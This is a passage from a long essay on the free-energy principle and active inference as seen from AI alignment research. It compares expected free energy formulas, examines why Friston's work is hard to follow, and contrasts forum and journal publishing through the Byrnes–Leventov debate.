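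They point out that a reward maximizer would behave like their agent if the loss counted as $1,001 and staying in the middle cost $1, and they consider the need for such tuning a weakness of rewards. But decision theory does not require utility to be linear in money, and whoever writes down P also has to choose its shape and sharpness.

### Four formulas for one quantity

Readers who check such claims will find several formulas for expected free energy in the literature. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) collected four and tried to derive them all from a single definition.

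| Formula | A plan scores well if it |
|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | leads to preferred states where observations are predictable |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | leads to preferred observations, from states where they are predictable |
| Minus information gain, minus pragmatic value | teaches the agent about the state and yields preferred observations |
| Expected energy minus entropy | leads to preferred states and observations while keeping many states possible |

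Champion and colleagues assumed that a state produces the same observations in the agent's preferences as in its forecast. Under that assumption, the second and third formulas are equal, the first and fourth are equal, and the second and third are never larger than the first and fourth, so the choice of definition matters. Risk over states can be derived by assuming that the agent will reach the distribution of states it prefers, but the two formulas about observations don't follow from risk over states. All four formulas can be recovered from risk over observations, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has derived risk over observations from anything more basic. They kept this conclusion in their 2026 revision of the paper.

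They treat an upper bound as good enough, arguing that minimizing it also minimizes the quantity below it, but this isn't always true. Suppose a sensor reads "1" with probability 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, and the agent's preference distribution gives state 1 a probability of 0.9. One plan reaches state 1 for certain and another reaches it with probability 0.75. Ambiguity is the same for both plans. The risk over states is 0.105 for the certain plan and 0.092 for the other, so an agent using this measure chooses the less reliable plan. The risk over observations is 0.0008 for the certain plan and 0.0018 for the other, so an agent using that measure chooses the certain plan. Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two definitions lead to different behaviour, but they do in this example.

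Their own example uses the same sensor and an agent that prefers to see "1" 80% of the time. Even if the agent stayed in state 1 forever, it would see "1" only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. So anyone who wants preferences over both states and observations can't freely choose the ones over observations.

This also limits the translation from utilities. The two readings can differ in βU by at most log 1.5 (about 0.41), so multiplying U by ten may no longer be possible. The difficulty is in moving from one kind of preference to the other. Champion and colleagues stress that programs using one kind with its matching formula work perfectly well.

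All four formulas agree when each observation reveals the state exactly. Friston and colleagues derived a similar agreement for systems with almost no random fluctuations, but their result doesn't cover the noisy settings where planning to gain information matters most.

The notation makes the differences harder to see. According to the 2024 version of the paper, many authors write P(o) both for the agent's preferences and for the probability that its model gives an observation. The first normally stays fixed, while the second changes as evidence comes in, and a reader applying Bayes' theorem can mistakenly switch from one to the other mid-derivation. The revised version says that this mostly affects older papers. It also states that preferences are not part of the generative model and uses a separate letter for them, T for target.

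### Reading without an agreed objective

Later work has not settled on one formula. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, argues that the free-energy principle doesn't determine a precise objective for action. He uses a single KL divergence for both perception and action instead of expected free energy. For action, this divergence differs by an entropy term from a version of expected free energy that, he says, nobody in the field has used.

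Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, instead recover expected free energy from variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the model. One of these priors makes a plan more probable when the states it leads to are more uncertain. Their version of expected free energy subtracts a third term, novelty, which measures how much the agent would learn about the fixed parameters of its model.

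These priors depend on the beliefs the agent is optimizing, whereas an ordinary prior is set before optimization begins. The derivation therefore shows that one can write expected free energy as a variational free energy, but not that an agent minimizing variational free energy must plan by minimizing expected free energy. It also leaves a second term, a penalty for changing beliefs, which the agent has to minimize along with expected free energy.

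Nuijten and colleagues also describe a known fault of planning by inference. An agent that plans by assuming it will succeed tends to assume good luck as well. An entropy correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues removes this fault and turns the objective back into expected reward. With the right entropy term, the probabilistic notation can therefore express ordinary utility maximization exactly.

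It is most practical for an outsider to discuss one formula from one paper at a time. The formula's behaviour depends mostly on whether the preferences are over states or observations, how sharp they are, and how entropy enters. Trying the formula on two actions, as in the table, takes a few minutes and is often more informative than the surrounding prose. Until someone specifies those details, "agents minimize expected free energy" is too vague to agree or conflict with "agents maximize expected utility". The alignment theorist has to be equally specific about what U applies to.

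Some criticism still applies when goals are translated between probabilities and utilities. *The utilitarian brain moving beyond the free energy principle* finds that attempts to explain decision-making from the principle alone can't account for behaviour in certain diagnostic, predictive and multi-armed bandit tasks. It attributes this failure to the lack of an adequate notion of subjective preference, or utility. Christiano's formula doesn't answer this criticism, because it only converts a utility function that somebody has already supplied.

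## Why the core theory is hard to follow

Many people who say they failed to understand Friston were well prepared to read him. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes an account of a journal club in Columbia University's psychiatry department, where fifteen researchers who worked with PET and fMRI brain scans spent an hour and a half on Friston's 2010 review of his theory. The group included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist, but they couldn't understand the paper. The session's leader then consulted a Princeton physicist, a Stanford neurophysiologist and a Cold Spring Harbor neurobiologist, who couldn't explain it either. The account probably comes from Freed (2010), in a review of *The default-mode, ego-functions and free-energy* and four other papers, including the one the club had read.

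In *The Genius Neuroscientist Who Might Hold the Key to True AI*, a WIRED profile of Friston, Raviv (2018) called the principle "maddeningly difficult to understand" and described whole rooms of very clever people who had failed to grasp it. Sennesh said his audience at MIRI was as confused as Scott Alexander. Kulveit is sympathetic to the theory, but he told Filan that many of the original papers are "sort of horrible" in how they present things.

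These are anecdotes, and a journal club that understood the paper would have had no reason to write about it. But the Columbia group knew a lot about brains and MIRI's staff know a lot about probability, so a gap in one field's training can't easily explain both failures, and the way the theory is built explains more.

### From random motion to free energy

In its general form, the theory starts with physics and gets to beliefs and actions only several steps later. The starting point is a random dynamical system, whose state drifts in a regular way while chance events push it around. A Langevin equation describes both kinds of motion. For a cup of cold tea that is x degrees warmer than the room, a simple version is:

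dx = −kx dt + √(2D) dW

The first term pulls the tea back towards room temperature at a rate k, and the second adds random fluctuations of strength D.

Eventually the tea reaches a steady state, in which the share of time it spends at each temperature stops changing. These shares form a bell curve p(x) around room temperature, with variance D/k. The surprise of a temperature, −log p(x), is kx²/2D plus a constant, so its slope is kx/D. The pull on the tea is therefore:

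−kx = −D × (slope of −log p(x))

On average, then, the tea drifts towards less surprising temperatures, but not in order to avoid surprise. The pull points to where p(x) is high because the curve p(x) describes where the pull and the fluctuations leave the tea in the long run. Readers can therefore misread the theory before it gets to brains, by taking surprise for a force acting on the tea.

The next step divides the system into an inside, an outside and a Markov blanket between them. In a house, for example, μ could be the indoor temperature, η the outdoor temperature and b the temperature of the walls, each measured from its average (the notation follows Ramstead and colleagues). The walls are a blanket if someone who already knows b learns nothing more about η from μ.

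Suppose that for every degree the walls are above their average temperature, the outdoor temperature is on average 2 degrees above its own average and the indoor temperature half a degree above its own. At any given wall temperature, multiplying the average indoor deviation by four then gives the average outdoor deviation. Ramstead and colleagues call a function like this σ, and they describe the inside as holding a belief about the outside because this function exists.

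Many readers will object that nothing in the house uses the belief. Ramstead and colleagues concede that the sense is "very trivial" and that "estimator" might be a better word. They also accept the stranger consequence that a thing's environment is itself an agent that models the thing. In this example, dividing by four instead of multiplying gives the outdoors a belief about the house.

The function doesn't always exist. In a perfectly insulated house, the average indoor temperature is the same whatever the state of the walls, so it can't encode anything about the weather. Ramstead and colleagues write as though a blanket were enough to guarantee that the function exists, and refer the reader to a lemma in another paper.

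Free energy appears only at this point. As in the cat example, it is a surprise plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs, but the surprise now concerns the walls and the indoor temperature together, not just an observation. If the belief has the right average and spread, the penalty is zero and free energy equals the surprise. In that case, "the house minimizes free energy" describes the same sort of drift as the tea's.

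The notation also makes the equations harder to check. Ramstead and colleagues introduce variational free energy as an upper bound on surprise, but a page later they say it measures how far the belief is from the correct one. They use F for that distance alone, while Mann and colleagues use it for the whole bound. In the example of the owner who ignored the cat's meow, the bound is 0.80 and the distance is 0.10.

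It is also unclear why an organism should minimize this particular bound. Adding any non-negative quantity to surprise gives an upper bound on it, as Mann and colleagues point out. The usual answer is that organisms can't evaluate surprise directly, but Mann and colleagues found that different sources give different reasons for this. Friston wrote in 2002 that no amount of processing can recover the parts of an object hidden behind something else. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy wrote that a creature would have to average over infinitely many copies of itself. Mann and colleagues don't think these reasons obviously fit together.

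Charlie Steiner, a commenter in the *God Help Us* thread, gave up after finding a similar gap. He had read a 2009 article by Friston that proposed a clear model of perception and action but didn't explain why anyone should expect it to be true. The article referred him to the 2010 review that the Columbia group had been unable to follow. He skimmed the review for a derivation of the equations and found "exactly nothing".

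### From present beliefs to plans

Active inference needs an agent that compares possible futures by their expected free energy, but the derivation so far doesn't deal with the future. The house has a "belief" about the current weather, but it doesn't plan for tomorrow's.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov says that much of the literature "papers over" this step. His example is a 2022 passage in which Friston and colleagues say that, "intuitively", expected free energy gives the most likely direction of travel, based on beliefs about the present. Leventov argues, however, that in the mathematics, the path a system's inside takes over some period encodes beliefs about the path of the outside over the *same* period. So the principle doesn't explain where beliefs about the future come from, or what makes a system act on them.

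Leventov concluded that active inference is a theory of agency "merely inspired by" the free-energy principle, with both of these as extra assumptions. He was tentative because he had noticed the problem only recently and thought that a paper by Ramstead and colleagues might solve it. He was defending the principle against Byrnes at the time, so his trouble following this step is unlikely to come from hostility or a lack of effort.

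### One name for several theories

The terminology makes this gap harder to see. In *Of woodlice and men*, an interview with Martin Fortier and Daniel Friedman that had appeared by early 2018, Friston said that "we have now taken to referring to the free energy principle as 'active inference'", a name he considered more accurate and less pretentious. But active inference is also the name of a process theory, a specific and testable account of how a system chooses what to do. Friston's usage therefore gives an unfalsifiable principle and a falsifiable theory the same name.

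Other writers relate active inference and the free-energy principle differently. Mann and colleagues treat active inference as the whole framework and the principle as its most famous tenet. Leventov complains that papers often call active inference a "corollary" of the principle, which implies that it follows from the principle alone.

Leventov also thinks that "active inference" has two meanings. It can be an architecture, a design that someone could build into a robot and compare with reinforcement learning, or a theory of agency, which says what anything must do to count as an agent. The textbook *Active Inference* has a chapter on each. The "Low Road" chapter starts from Bayesian inference, and the "High Road" chapter starts from what an organism must do to keep existing. Leventov believes that authors often mean one while readers understand the other.

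"Free-energy principle" is no more stable. Mann and colleagues separate three statements that share the name:

- Choose the beliefs that minimize free energy.
- Choose the action that minimizes expected free energy.
- Any system that survives long enough will appear to minimize free energy.

The first two are advice and the third is a description. The symbol p has a different meaning in each: the agent's probabilities in the first, both its probabilities and its preferences in the second, and how often its successful ancestors were in each state in the third. Mann and colleagues write that a ball bearing rolls downhill as if it were trying to reduce its gravitational energy, and that some animal might always seek low ground to escape predators. One equation could describe both, but only the animal would need a representation of where low ground is.

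The principle needs further assumptions before it gives an account of the brain. Friston says that three approximations lead to predictive coding, the theory that the brain passes on prediction errors. The mean-field approximation treats parts of a belief as independent of one another, the Laplace approximation treats beliefs as bell curves, and the adiabatic approximation lets fast variables settle while slow ones stay fixed. Any of these might not hold in a real brain.

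The principle has also changed over time.

| Version | What it applies to | What counts as surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Brain theory, from 2003 to about 2010 | Perception, and later action | Sensory input that the brain's model makes improbable |
| Physics of "things", from 2013 and in a 2019 monograph | Anything with a Markov blanket and a steady state | A state that the thing is rarely in |
| Path version, 2022 | Also things without a steady state | A path far from the expected one |

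The 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, builds a theory of anything distinguishable from its surroundings, starting from the Langevin equation. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) answers a critique of this version by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who argued that the principle, written in terms of how probable each state is, reveals little about the motion of many physical systems. For example, two particles can circle the same point in opposite directions and still spend the same share of their time in every place, so their steady states are identical even though they move differently.

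The path version assigns probabilities to whole histories instead of single states, so it can cover a growing child, who has no steady state. Ramstead and colleagues treat the older version as a limiting case of the newer one. Leventov warned Byrnes that judging the principle on work from before 2022 "may not do it justice", but the 2018 thread was about that older work. An outsider who had mastered the 2010 review would still have to learn why the theory used a steady state, and then that it doesn't require one.

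### Worked examples and code

A reader who can't follow a derivation can sometimes learn a theory from a program that uses it. The commenter jamii tried this with the multi-armed bandit (slot-machine) problem. Besides the missing steps and inconsistent notation, jamii reported that Friston "doesn't seem to have released any of the code for his game-playing examples" and that the papers don't all implement the same model.

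The complaint about code was mistaken but understandable. SPM, the free software for analysing brain scans that Friston's group distributes, already contained demonstrations of active inference, including a maze and a car that has to get out of a valley. But a machine learning programmer wouldn't think to look in a brain-imaging package, and SPM was written for MATLAB, a commercial program. What seem to be jamii's reading notes from that day list working software for a model of reading, so some of the code had evidently been found.

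The working solution that jamii had asked for came about four years later, in a Python library called pymdp. Its developers, who include Friston, described it in a 2022 paper, and its tutorials include a bandit problem. Other researchers have since compared active inference with established bandit algorithms and run it alongside reinforcement learning in standard test environments. This barrier has therefore largely gone.

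The other complaint was sound, and Sennesh answered it with "Bingo". He explained that Friston, who trained as a physicist, wanted the principle to resemble a physical law more than a computer program. Nearly any program that does variational inference and treats actions as something to optimize "implements" it in some way. Sennesh compared the principle to "supervised learning", a family of methods, rather than to a particular neural network. jamii found this short reply more informative than most of the papers.

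Even a worked example can mislead someone who doesn't know which parts come from the principle. The clearest one jamii found was the car in the valley, which has to climb out instead of resting at the bottom. Sennesh called it "downright cheating". Friston first shows the car the right trajectory and lets it learn to expect that path, but not to act. Then he switches off the learning, so the only way left to reduce free energy is to drive along the expected path. The goal came from the training, and the principle doesn't determine when to switch off the learning. A defender could reply that active inference represents a goal this way, as an expectation that doesn't update. Someone who hoped to see purposeful behaviour emerge from minimizing free energy would still come away with the wrong idea of what the simulation had shown.

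### Is it a tautology?

Steiner thought the model in the 2009 article was "not at all tautological". In the same thread, another commenter called the free-energy principle unfalsifiable and thought that was a bad start. They could both be right, because people use the name "free-energy principle" for very different kinds of claims.

| Claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| Free energy is never lower than surprise | A mistake in the proof |
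| Anything with a blanket and a steady state looks as if it minimizes free energy | A mistake in the proof, or a missing condition |
| Living things have blankets and steady states | Measurements of living things |
| People choose the plans with the lowest expected free energy | The choices that people make |
| The brain uses a mean-field approximation | Recordings from the brain |

In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead and colleagues agree with critics that the free-energy principle can't be falsified. They say a principle has no empirical content, so trying to falsify it is a category error, like trying to falsify calculus or group theory. For any particular system, the generative model that the scientist chooses does "most of the heavy lifting", and choosing it is often difficult.

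This is a good answer for the top two rows of the table. It doesn't cover the third, because mathematics can be correct and still fail to apply. Nobody can falsify calculus, but a curve has no derivative at a sharp corner. Ramstead and colleagues make this distinction easier to miss by calling the principle "the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics" in their abstract. They mean that it makes the best use of what the modeller already knows, and they argue this from its equivalence to a standard method called constrained maximum entropy. A casual reader could easily think they were reporting a discovery about nature.

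A toy model by Mann and colleagues shows how little the second row can mean. An agent dies if its temperature moves more than three units from zero. One version of the agent steers towards zero, and its free energy stays around 2. Another flips a coin at each step, reaches a temperature of 4 after 80 steps and dies, at which point its free energy becomes infinite. It becomes infinite only because the model gives fatal temperatures a probability of zero. Mann and colleagues call the underlying point "rather banal", since living things can only be in states that they can survive.

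The guide's explanation, though meant to make the theory easier to follow, also contains a slip. It states that free energy in this example is the same whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. But by its formula, an agent at temperature zero has a free energy of 1.61 if it is certain and 0.92 if it is completely undecided. The slip doesn't affect the guide's conclusion.

Writers often move down the table without saying so. Byrnes had pointed out that the principle would also apply to an organism with nothing to learn, and he objected to sentences like "In order to minimize free energy, the agent learns an internal model" of its environment. He compared them to saying that stars burn hydrogen as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything, so it can't be the reason that stars burn hydrogen. Adding "if the agent also has a model that it can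 update" to the sentence would remove his objection, although he would still doubt that the principle had contributed anything.

### How much difficulty the writing adds

Some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself. Stochastic calculus and variational inference take time to learn, and few people know both. The theory is also unfinished, so clearer writing can't remove all the confusion. Kulveit compared it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when many people had different ideas and it was unclear which formulations were equivalent.

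The order of exposition is a choice, however. In *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, Beck defends the principle but agrees that its presentation is a big problem. Its proponents begin with mathematical physics and work towards inference and beliefs because they want to explain how mind arises from matter. He says they could have started with inference and beliefs instead, and put the Langevin dynamics in a footnote to a much simpler derivation. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (2024) has since taken a step in that direction by starting from generative models, which it describes as more tractable than using random dynamical systems explicitly.

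Sennesh's explanation of active inference in the 2018 thread also begins with inference, using a model P of the world and an approximate belief Q. Sennesh adds the position of the body to P, since what people sense depends on where their body is, and motor commands to Q. He then fixes part of P to represent "I am eating pizza". Sensory evidence keeps most of Q from changing, so only the motor commands are free to change, and they move the body towards the slice. An alignment theorist who knows variational inference could follow this in a few minutes, without needing the concepts of a steady state or a Markov blanket.

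This comparison isn't quite fair, because Sennesh said he was simplifying. He thought the "pure" version was too complicated and badly written to give anyone a useful intuition. And for readers who want to know how matter could have beliefs at all, the physics that Beck would move to a footnote is the main argument. But most alignment theorists want to know how an agent represents goals and acts on them, and the usual order gives them the hardest and least relevant material first.

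A brief explanation would have removed other obstacles. Qiaochu Yuan, another commenter in the thread, gave up on Friston's paper about depression partly because it kept calling the mean and precision "sufficient statistics", meaning that they summarize everything relevant about a distribution. Yuan knew that this holds for bell curves but not for distributions in general. Friston's models usually assume bell curves, under the name of the Laplace approximation, and a reminder of this would have cleared up the confusion. An author could state almost as briefly that the step from present beliefs to plans is an assumption. The derivation would still be missing, but readers could stop looking for it.

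## Journals and forums as places to publish

Leventov argues in a forum post that the free-energy principle leaves planning unexplained, but someone who follows Friston's work through journals is unlikely to come across it. Journals have also published criticism of the principle, which a LessWrong reader can miss just as easily. Writing either kind of text more clearly wouldn't help these readers find it.

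### Articles with invited replies

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who comment on it in private, and the authors usually revise it before publication. This tends to take months. Friston and his collaborators often post a preprint in the meantime, so outsiders can read their claims early and for free, though outsiders normally can't read the referees' objections.

Some journals add a public round of criticism. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepts a long "target article", invites short commentaries from researchers in several fields, and publishes these with the authors' reply. In October 2021 it published online *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues. They argued that writers on the free-energy principle use "Markov blanket" in two different senses, as a statistical tool for identifying which variables a modeller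 can safely ignore and as a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In their view, the mathematics supports the first use, but the second needs extra philosophical assumptions.

The commentaries followed in September 2022. In one of them, *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin (2022) warned that a theory meant to explain everything in principle may explain nothing in practice. Anyone can read the commentary's abstract and reference list, but the argument is behind a paywall.

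*Physics of Life Reviews* ran a similar exchange in 2023 about *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, a 28-page article in which Friston and colleagues developed the path version of the theory. Pagnoni (2023) contributed *An exciting path ahead*, a three-page comment with 22 references. He remembered hearing Friston present the principle at a conference in Florence in 2006 and being "equally intrigued and taken aback". He welcomed the path version because it no longer requires a steady state, an assumption critics had questioned. His comment has no equations and doesn't check any of Friston's.

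These two commentaries show that a published reply may endorse an article or give a general warning without testing the derivation, though they can't show how critical either exchange was as a whole. The editors also control who takes part, so an alignment researcher can't simply add an objection. But the exchange is easy to find later because the journal publishes the article and the replies together and gives each a permanent identifier.

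### Posts, votes and edits

On LessWrong, moderators check a new user's first post or comment before it appears, and they reject some. Approved users can publish immediately. Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum, and they can also promote posts there from LessWrong. Its founders chose a forum over a journal or conference because they expected a forum to allow faster and more comprehensive peer review. Readers vote on posts and comments, established users' votes count for more, and the scores affect how prominently the site displays them.

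Authors often ask people to check their drafts. Byrnes thanks four people, including the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, for critical comments on a draft of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. But he chose them himself, and no editor decided whether he had answered them. Public criticism followed the same week, when Leventov posted a long reply on 3 March 2023. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* took eleven months to follow the target article with commentaries, although it collected responses from many people in that time.

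Authors can also change a post after others have criticized it. Byrnes added a note on his reading in May 2023, a new objection in December 2024 and the stricter definition of "prediction" in June 2026. These changes improved the post, but they make Leventov's complaint that Byrnes hadn't defined his terms puzzling to anyone who reads only the current version. A journal article stays as its critics read it, including its mistakes, unless the journal publishes a correction.

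Votes mostly reward what readers like in the first few days, so LessWrong also holds a yearly review. In a note under ILIAD's announcement of an alignment conference, LessWrong describes the review as a way to select posts that have stood the test of time, and as "hopefully" better than votes at judging lasting value. A post has to be about a year old to qualify, and the site features the top fifty or so.

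Credit earned on a forum is hard to use elsewhere, especially for someone who writes under a pseudonym. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, sorted alignment texts by topic and listed the most prolific writers on each. "Diffractor" ranked fifth in the group closest to agent foundations, with 44 articles. Regular readers can judge that work for themselves, but a hiring committee in a neuroscience department would have trouble identifying the author.

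### One idea as a post and as a paper

Kulveit published the same idea in both kinds of venue. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* appeared on LessWrong in April 2023. Later that year, *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) developed the argument for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to both texts, a language model resembles an active inference agent, except that it barely perceives the effects of its own actions, and this gap is likely to close.

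| | Forum post | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length without notes or references | About 2,200 words | About 2,700 words |
| Sources | Four works in footnotes, others as links | 30 references |
| Usual name for the system | GPT | LLM |
| Opening | A story about two caves | A summary of how people view language models |
| Statements of confidence | Labels on three sections | Ordinary hedges, such as "we expect" |

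The post is written for readers who know Janus's essay on simulators, and much of it translates that essay into the neuroscientists' terms. It also mentions "inner simulator", an exercise taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to LessWrong. The paper replaces the exercise and the translation table with a survey of rival views, including the claim by Emily Bender and colleagues that language models are "stochastic parrots" that produce text without any model of the world. It also describes a model's outputs as the "action states" of a Markov blanket, a technical term the post had avoided.

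Academic convention improved the argument in at least one place. Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and others had argued that living things learn meaning by acting on the world, which passive AI systems cannot do. The post doesn't mention this position, but in the paper Kulveit and colleagues describe it and reply that the difference may mostly disappear as models get quicker feedback on their actions.

They also apply the theory to hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. They ask the reader to imagine someone who senses nothing but overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If a voice says that a woman drew her sword and shouted "Heretics must die!", the listener can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A brain in that position would find invented worlds as real as the actual one. On this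 view, some hallucination is expected, and presenting training documents in a more stable context might reduce it.

The paper is less clear than the post about how sure its authors are. Forum writers often state an "epistemic status", meaning how confident they are in what follows. The post's section on what happens when the feedback loop closes is labelled "Speculative" and includes the claim that models will become more self-aware. The paper calls this claim "a straightforward prediction of the active inference frame". The two descriptions are compatible, since a prediction can follow directly from a speculative theory, but someone who reads only the paper won't see the warning.

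The post also says that nothing in the argument requires GPT to want anything or be an agent in the usual sense. The paper says that closing the loop would make models "more agentic" and could lead to "a drive to modify the world". The paper also leaves out fixed priors, so it does not explain how active inference represents a goal.

The post and the paper also credit people differently. According to the post, the ideas were mostly Kulveit's, Hadshar did most of the writing, and Leventov and von Stengel gave comments. The paper lists Leventov and von Stengel among its authors and Hadshar in the acknowledgements. Much of the paper's text is new, so the change may simply reflect who worked on it.

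Responses to the post are easier to trace than responses to the paper. By the end of July 2026, 27 other forum posts and comments linked to the post. That count overstates its independent influence, because the three highest-scoring ones are by Kulveit, one is a cross-post and another is a list of voting results. One of the 27 dates from February 2023, two months before the post, so its author must have added the link later. NeurIPS's page for the paper has an abstract but no reviews or discussion.

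That page also calls the paper *Bridging Predictive Minds* and names Kulveit as its only author. A machine learning bibliography calls it *Predictive Minds* and also lists only Kulveit, so anyone searching for Leventov's name could miss both records. The forum post now links to the paper at the top, but the paper doesn't cite the post, so the paper's readers have no direct way to find the translation table, which might help them most.

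### Finding and citing the other side

Byrnes is unusually open about how he learned the theory he criticizes. He says his knowledge comes mainly from five books:

- *Surfing Uncertainty* by Andy Clark
- *The Predictive Mind* by Jakob Hohwy
- *The Hidden Spring* by Mark Solms
- *How Emotions Are Made* by Lisa Feldman Barrett
- *Being You* by Anil Seth

At least three of the books are for a general audience, and none is by Friston. He then mentions blog posts and a number of papers, some by Friston. He also thanks Sennesh and Beren Millidge, who has published on active inference, for trying to explain the principle to him.

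This is a sensible way into a difficult subject, but it affects which claims he criticizes. He complains, for example, that the literature sometimes confuses what an animal learns in its lifetime with what evolution built into it. He wrote this after reading a book by Solms, and says he hasn't kept track of how often he has seen the mistake. The criticism may be fair to the book but not apply to the theory.

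The objection Byrnes added in December 2024 is a better test of whether the venue mattered. He points out that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, and says he has yet to see anyone grapple with this in a way that makes sense to him. But Sun and Firestone had raised almost the same problem in a journal in 2020, using the example of the drinker, and Van de Cruys and colleagues had replied with their account of precision. Byrnes may have read the exchange and found the reply unconvincing, as his wording doesn't rule this out. If he hadn't read it, he was repeating an argument without knowing that its next two steps were already in print.

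Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) shows which alignment work a researcher on the free-energy side may draw on. Kiefer, a philosopher with posts at Monash University and VERSES, argues that an AI can truly have values only if its physical dynamics directly carry out its thinking, as he believes a brain's do. His 144 references include only one from the Alignment Forum, Byrnes's series on the safety of brain-like AI, which he cites for the idea that part of the brain contains hard-coded drives. He doesn't cite Byrnes's post against the free-energy principle. His other sources on alignment include preprints, a doctoral thesis and company blogs.

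Kiefer picked up the term "inner alignment" from one of those preprints, by Hubinger and colleagues, and he seems to misapply it. He uses it for cases where designers fail to specify the reward they intended, which Hubinger and colleagues call *outer* alignment. In their terms, inner alignment fails when training produces a system that pursues some goal other than the one it was trained on. Forum writers use this distinction routinely, and a reader from that community would probably have caught the slip.

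*Predictive Minds* has a similar reference list, although its authors know the forums well. One of its 30 references is to a LessWrong post by Leventov, one of the paper's authors. It cites Janus's essay from a separate website. Together the two papers have 174 references, two of them to forum posts.

Two papers are too few to describe a whole literature. Citations also undercount what people have read, because an author who finds an idea on a forum may cite the preprint instead. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, published their work both on a forum and as a preprint. Academic papers can also cite forum posts directly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long formal survey of the field, cites an Alignment Forum post about problems with AI debate alongside ordinary papers.

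Neither group seems to have had a reliable way to search the other's work. The forum post *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests systematically searching technical AI papers for results that matter to safety. Its author knew of no such effort and thought the existing process had developed informally. Alignment researchers have good reason to follow AI papers, so if their search of those papers was informal, their search of theoretical neuroscience was probably at least as informal.

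### Alignment's move towards formal publication

How much alignment research is on forums depends on what one counts. Kirchner and colleagues first collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints, which makes the forum look three times as large. However, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the shorter forum version of their study, explains that the number of preprints appeared to fall after 2019 only because the collection had missed recent papers.

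They trained a classifier to find missing preprints and added 4,621, which reverses the ratio. Given one alignment preprint and one paper cited by such preprints, the classifier would score the alignment preprint higher about 75% of the time, so some of the additions probably belong to other fields. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to another survey that year called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

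The split by subject is more important for readers of Friston. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work, including research on the foundations of agency, tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on training and testing AI systems as preprints. A neuroscientist who searched only preprints would have found plenty about alignment but less of the work closest to the free-energy principle. These findings are from 2022, and alignment has since acquired more formal venues.

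ILIAD is a conference series that publishes proceedings. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025) described a "gulf" between academia and the most important alignment work, and reported that some academics accuse alignment researchers of neglecting earlier literature and duplicating it. Wentworth's rediscovery of Friston's formula fits that complaint. The first issue of the proceedings had nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers assigned reviewers at random from among the authors, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. In the comments, a reader proposed a paper comparing how different fields define an "agent". The organizers said they would love to see one that covered both the conventional literature and the Alignment Forum.

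AAAI, a major AI conference, also had a separate alignment track at its 2026 meeting. Papers were due by 1 August 2025, and authors got final decisions on 8 November, which is slow by forum standards but much faster than the first ILIAD proceedings.

The most ambitious attempt is the Alignment Journal, a new journal for foundational work that *An alignment journal* announced in 2026. Its founders think forums spread ideas very quickly but rarely provide deep expert review, except for the most popular posts. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with bonuses for speed. One reviewer will also write a public "reviewer abstract" explaining the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. This could be more useful to someone from another field than a forum score or a bare acceptance.

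In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open to everyone in October. Kosoy, a senior editor, and Christiano, an adviser, both took part in the 2018 thread about Friston. Another senior editor, Andrew Saxe, is a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, where Friston also works.

Even so, the journal may not take much work on active inference at first. It welcomes papers on agent foundations, information theory and "statistical physics and stochastic dynamics", which could cover a paper that derives free energy from a Langevin equation. But it says it is currently unlikely to review cognitive science or mathematical psychology. A study of whether people choose plans with the lowest expected free energy would probably have to be published elsewhere, although few other kinds of paper could test the theory.

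Authors who want to reach both groups will also have to choose where to publish, because the journal won't accept a paper that has already appeared in another journal. It does encourage preprints, and it will consider a substantially extended workshop paper. *Predictive Minds* could qualify on that basis, if the editors didn't count it as cognitive science.

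## What each side accepts as a good argument

Readers who find and understand the other community's work still have to decide whether it gives them reason to change their minds. Byrnes and Leventov argued publicly about this in early 2023, and readers continued the argument in the comments under both posts. Leventov defended academic habits of argument, which his most persistent critic rejected. Leventov also wrote on LessWrong, however, so the dispute wasn't purely between forum and journal.

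### Byrnes asks for an example

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. But he accepts that the cortex predicts its sensory input. He also has no objection to the hypothesis that part of the brain does approximate Bayesian inference, even if the calculations include a term called "variational free energy", because that hypothesis could turn out to be false.

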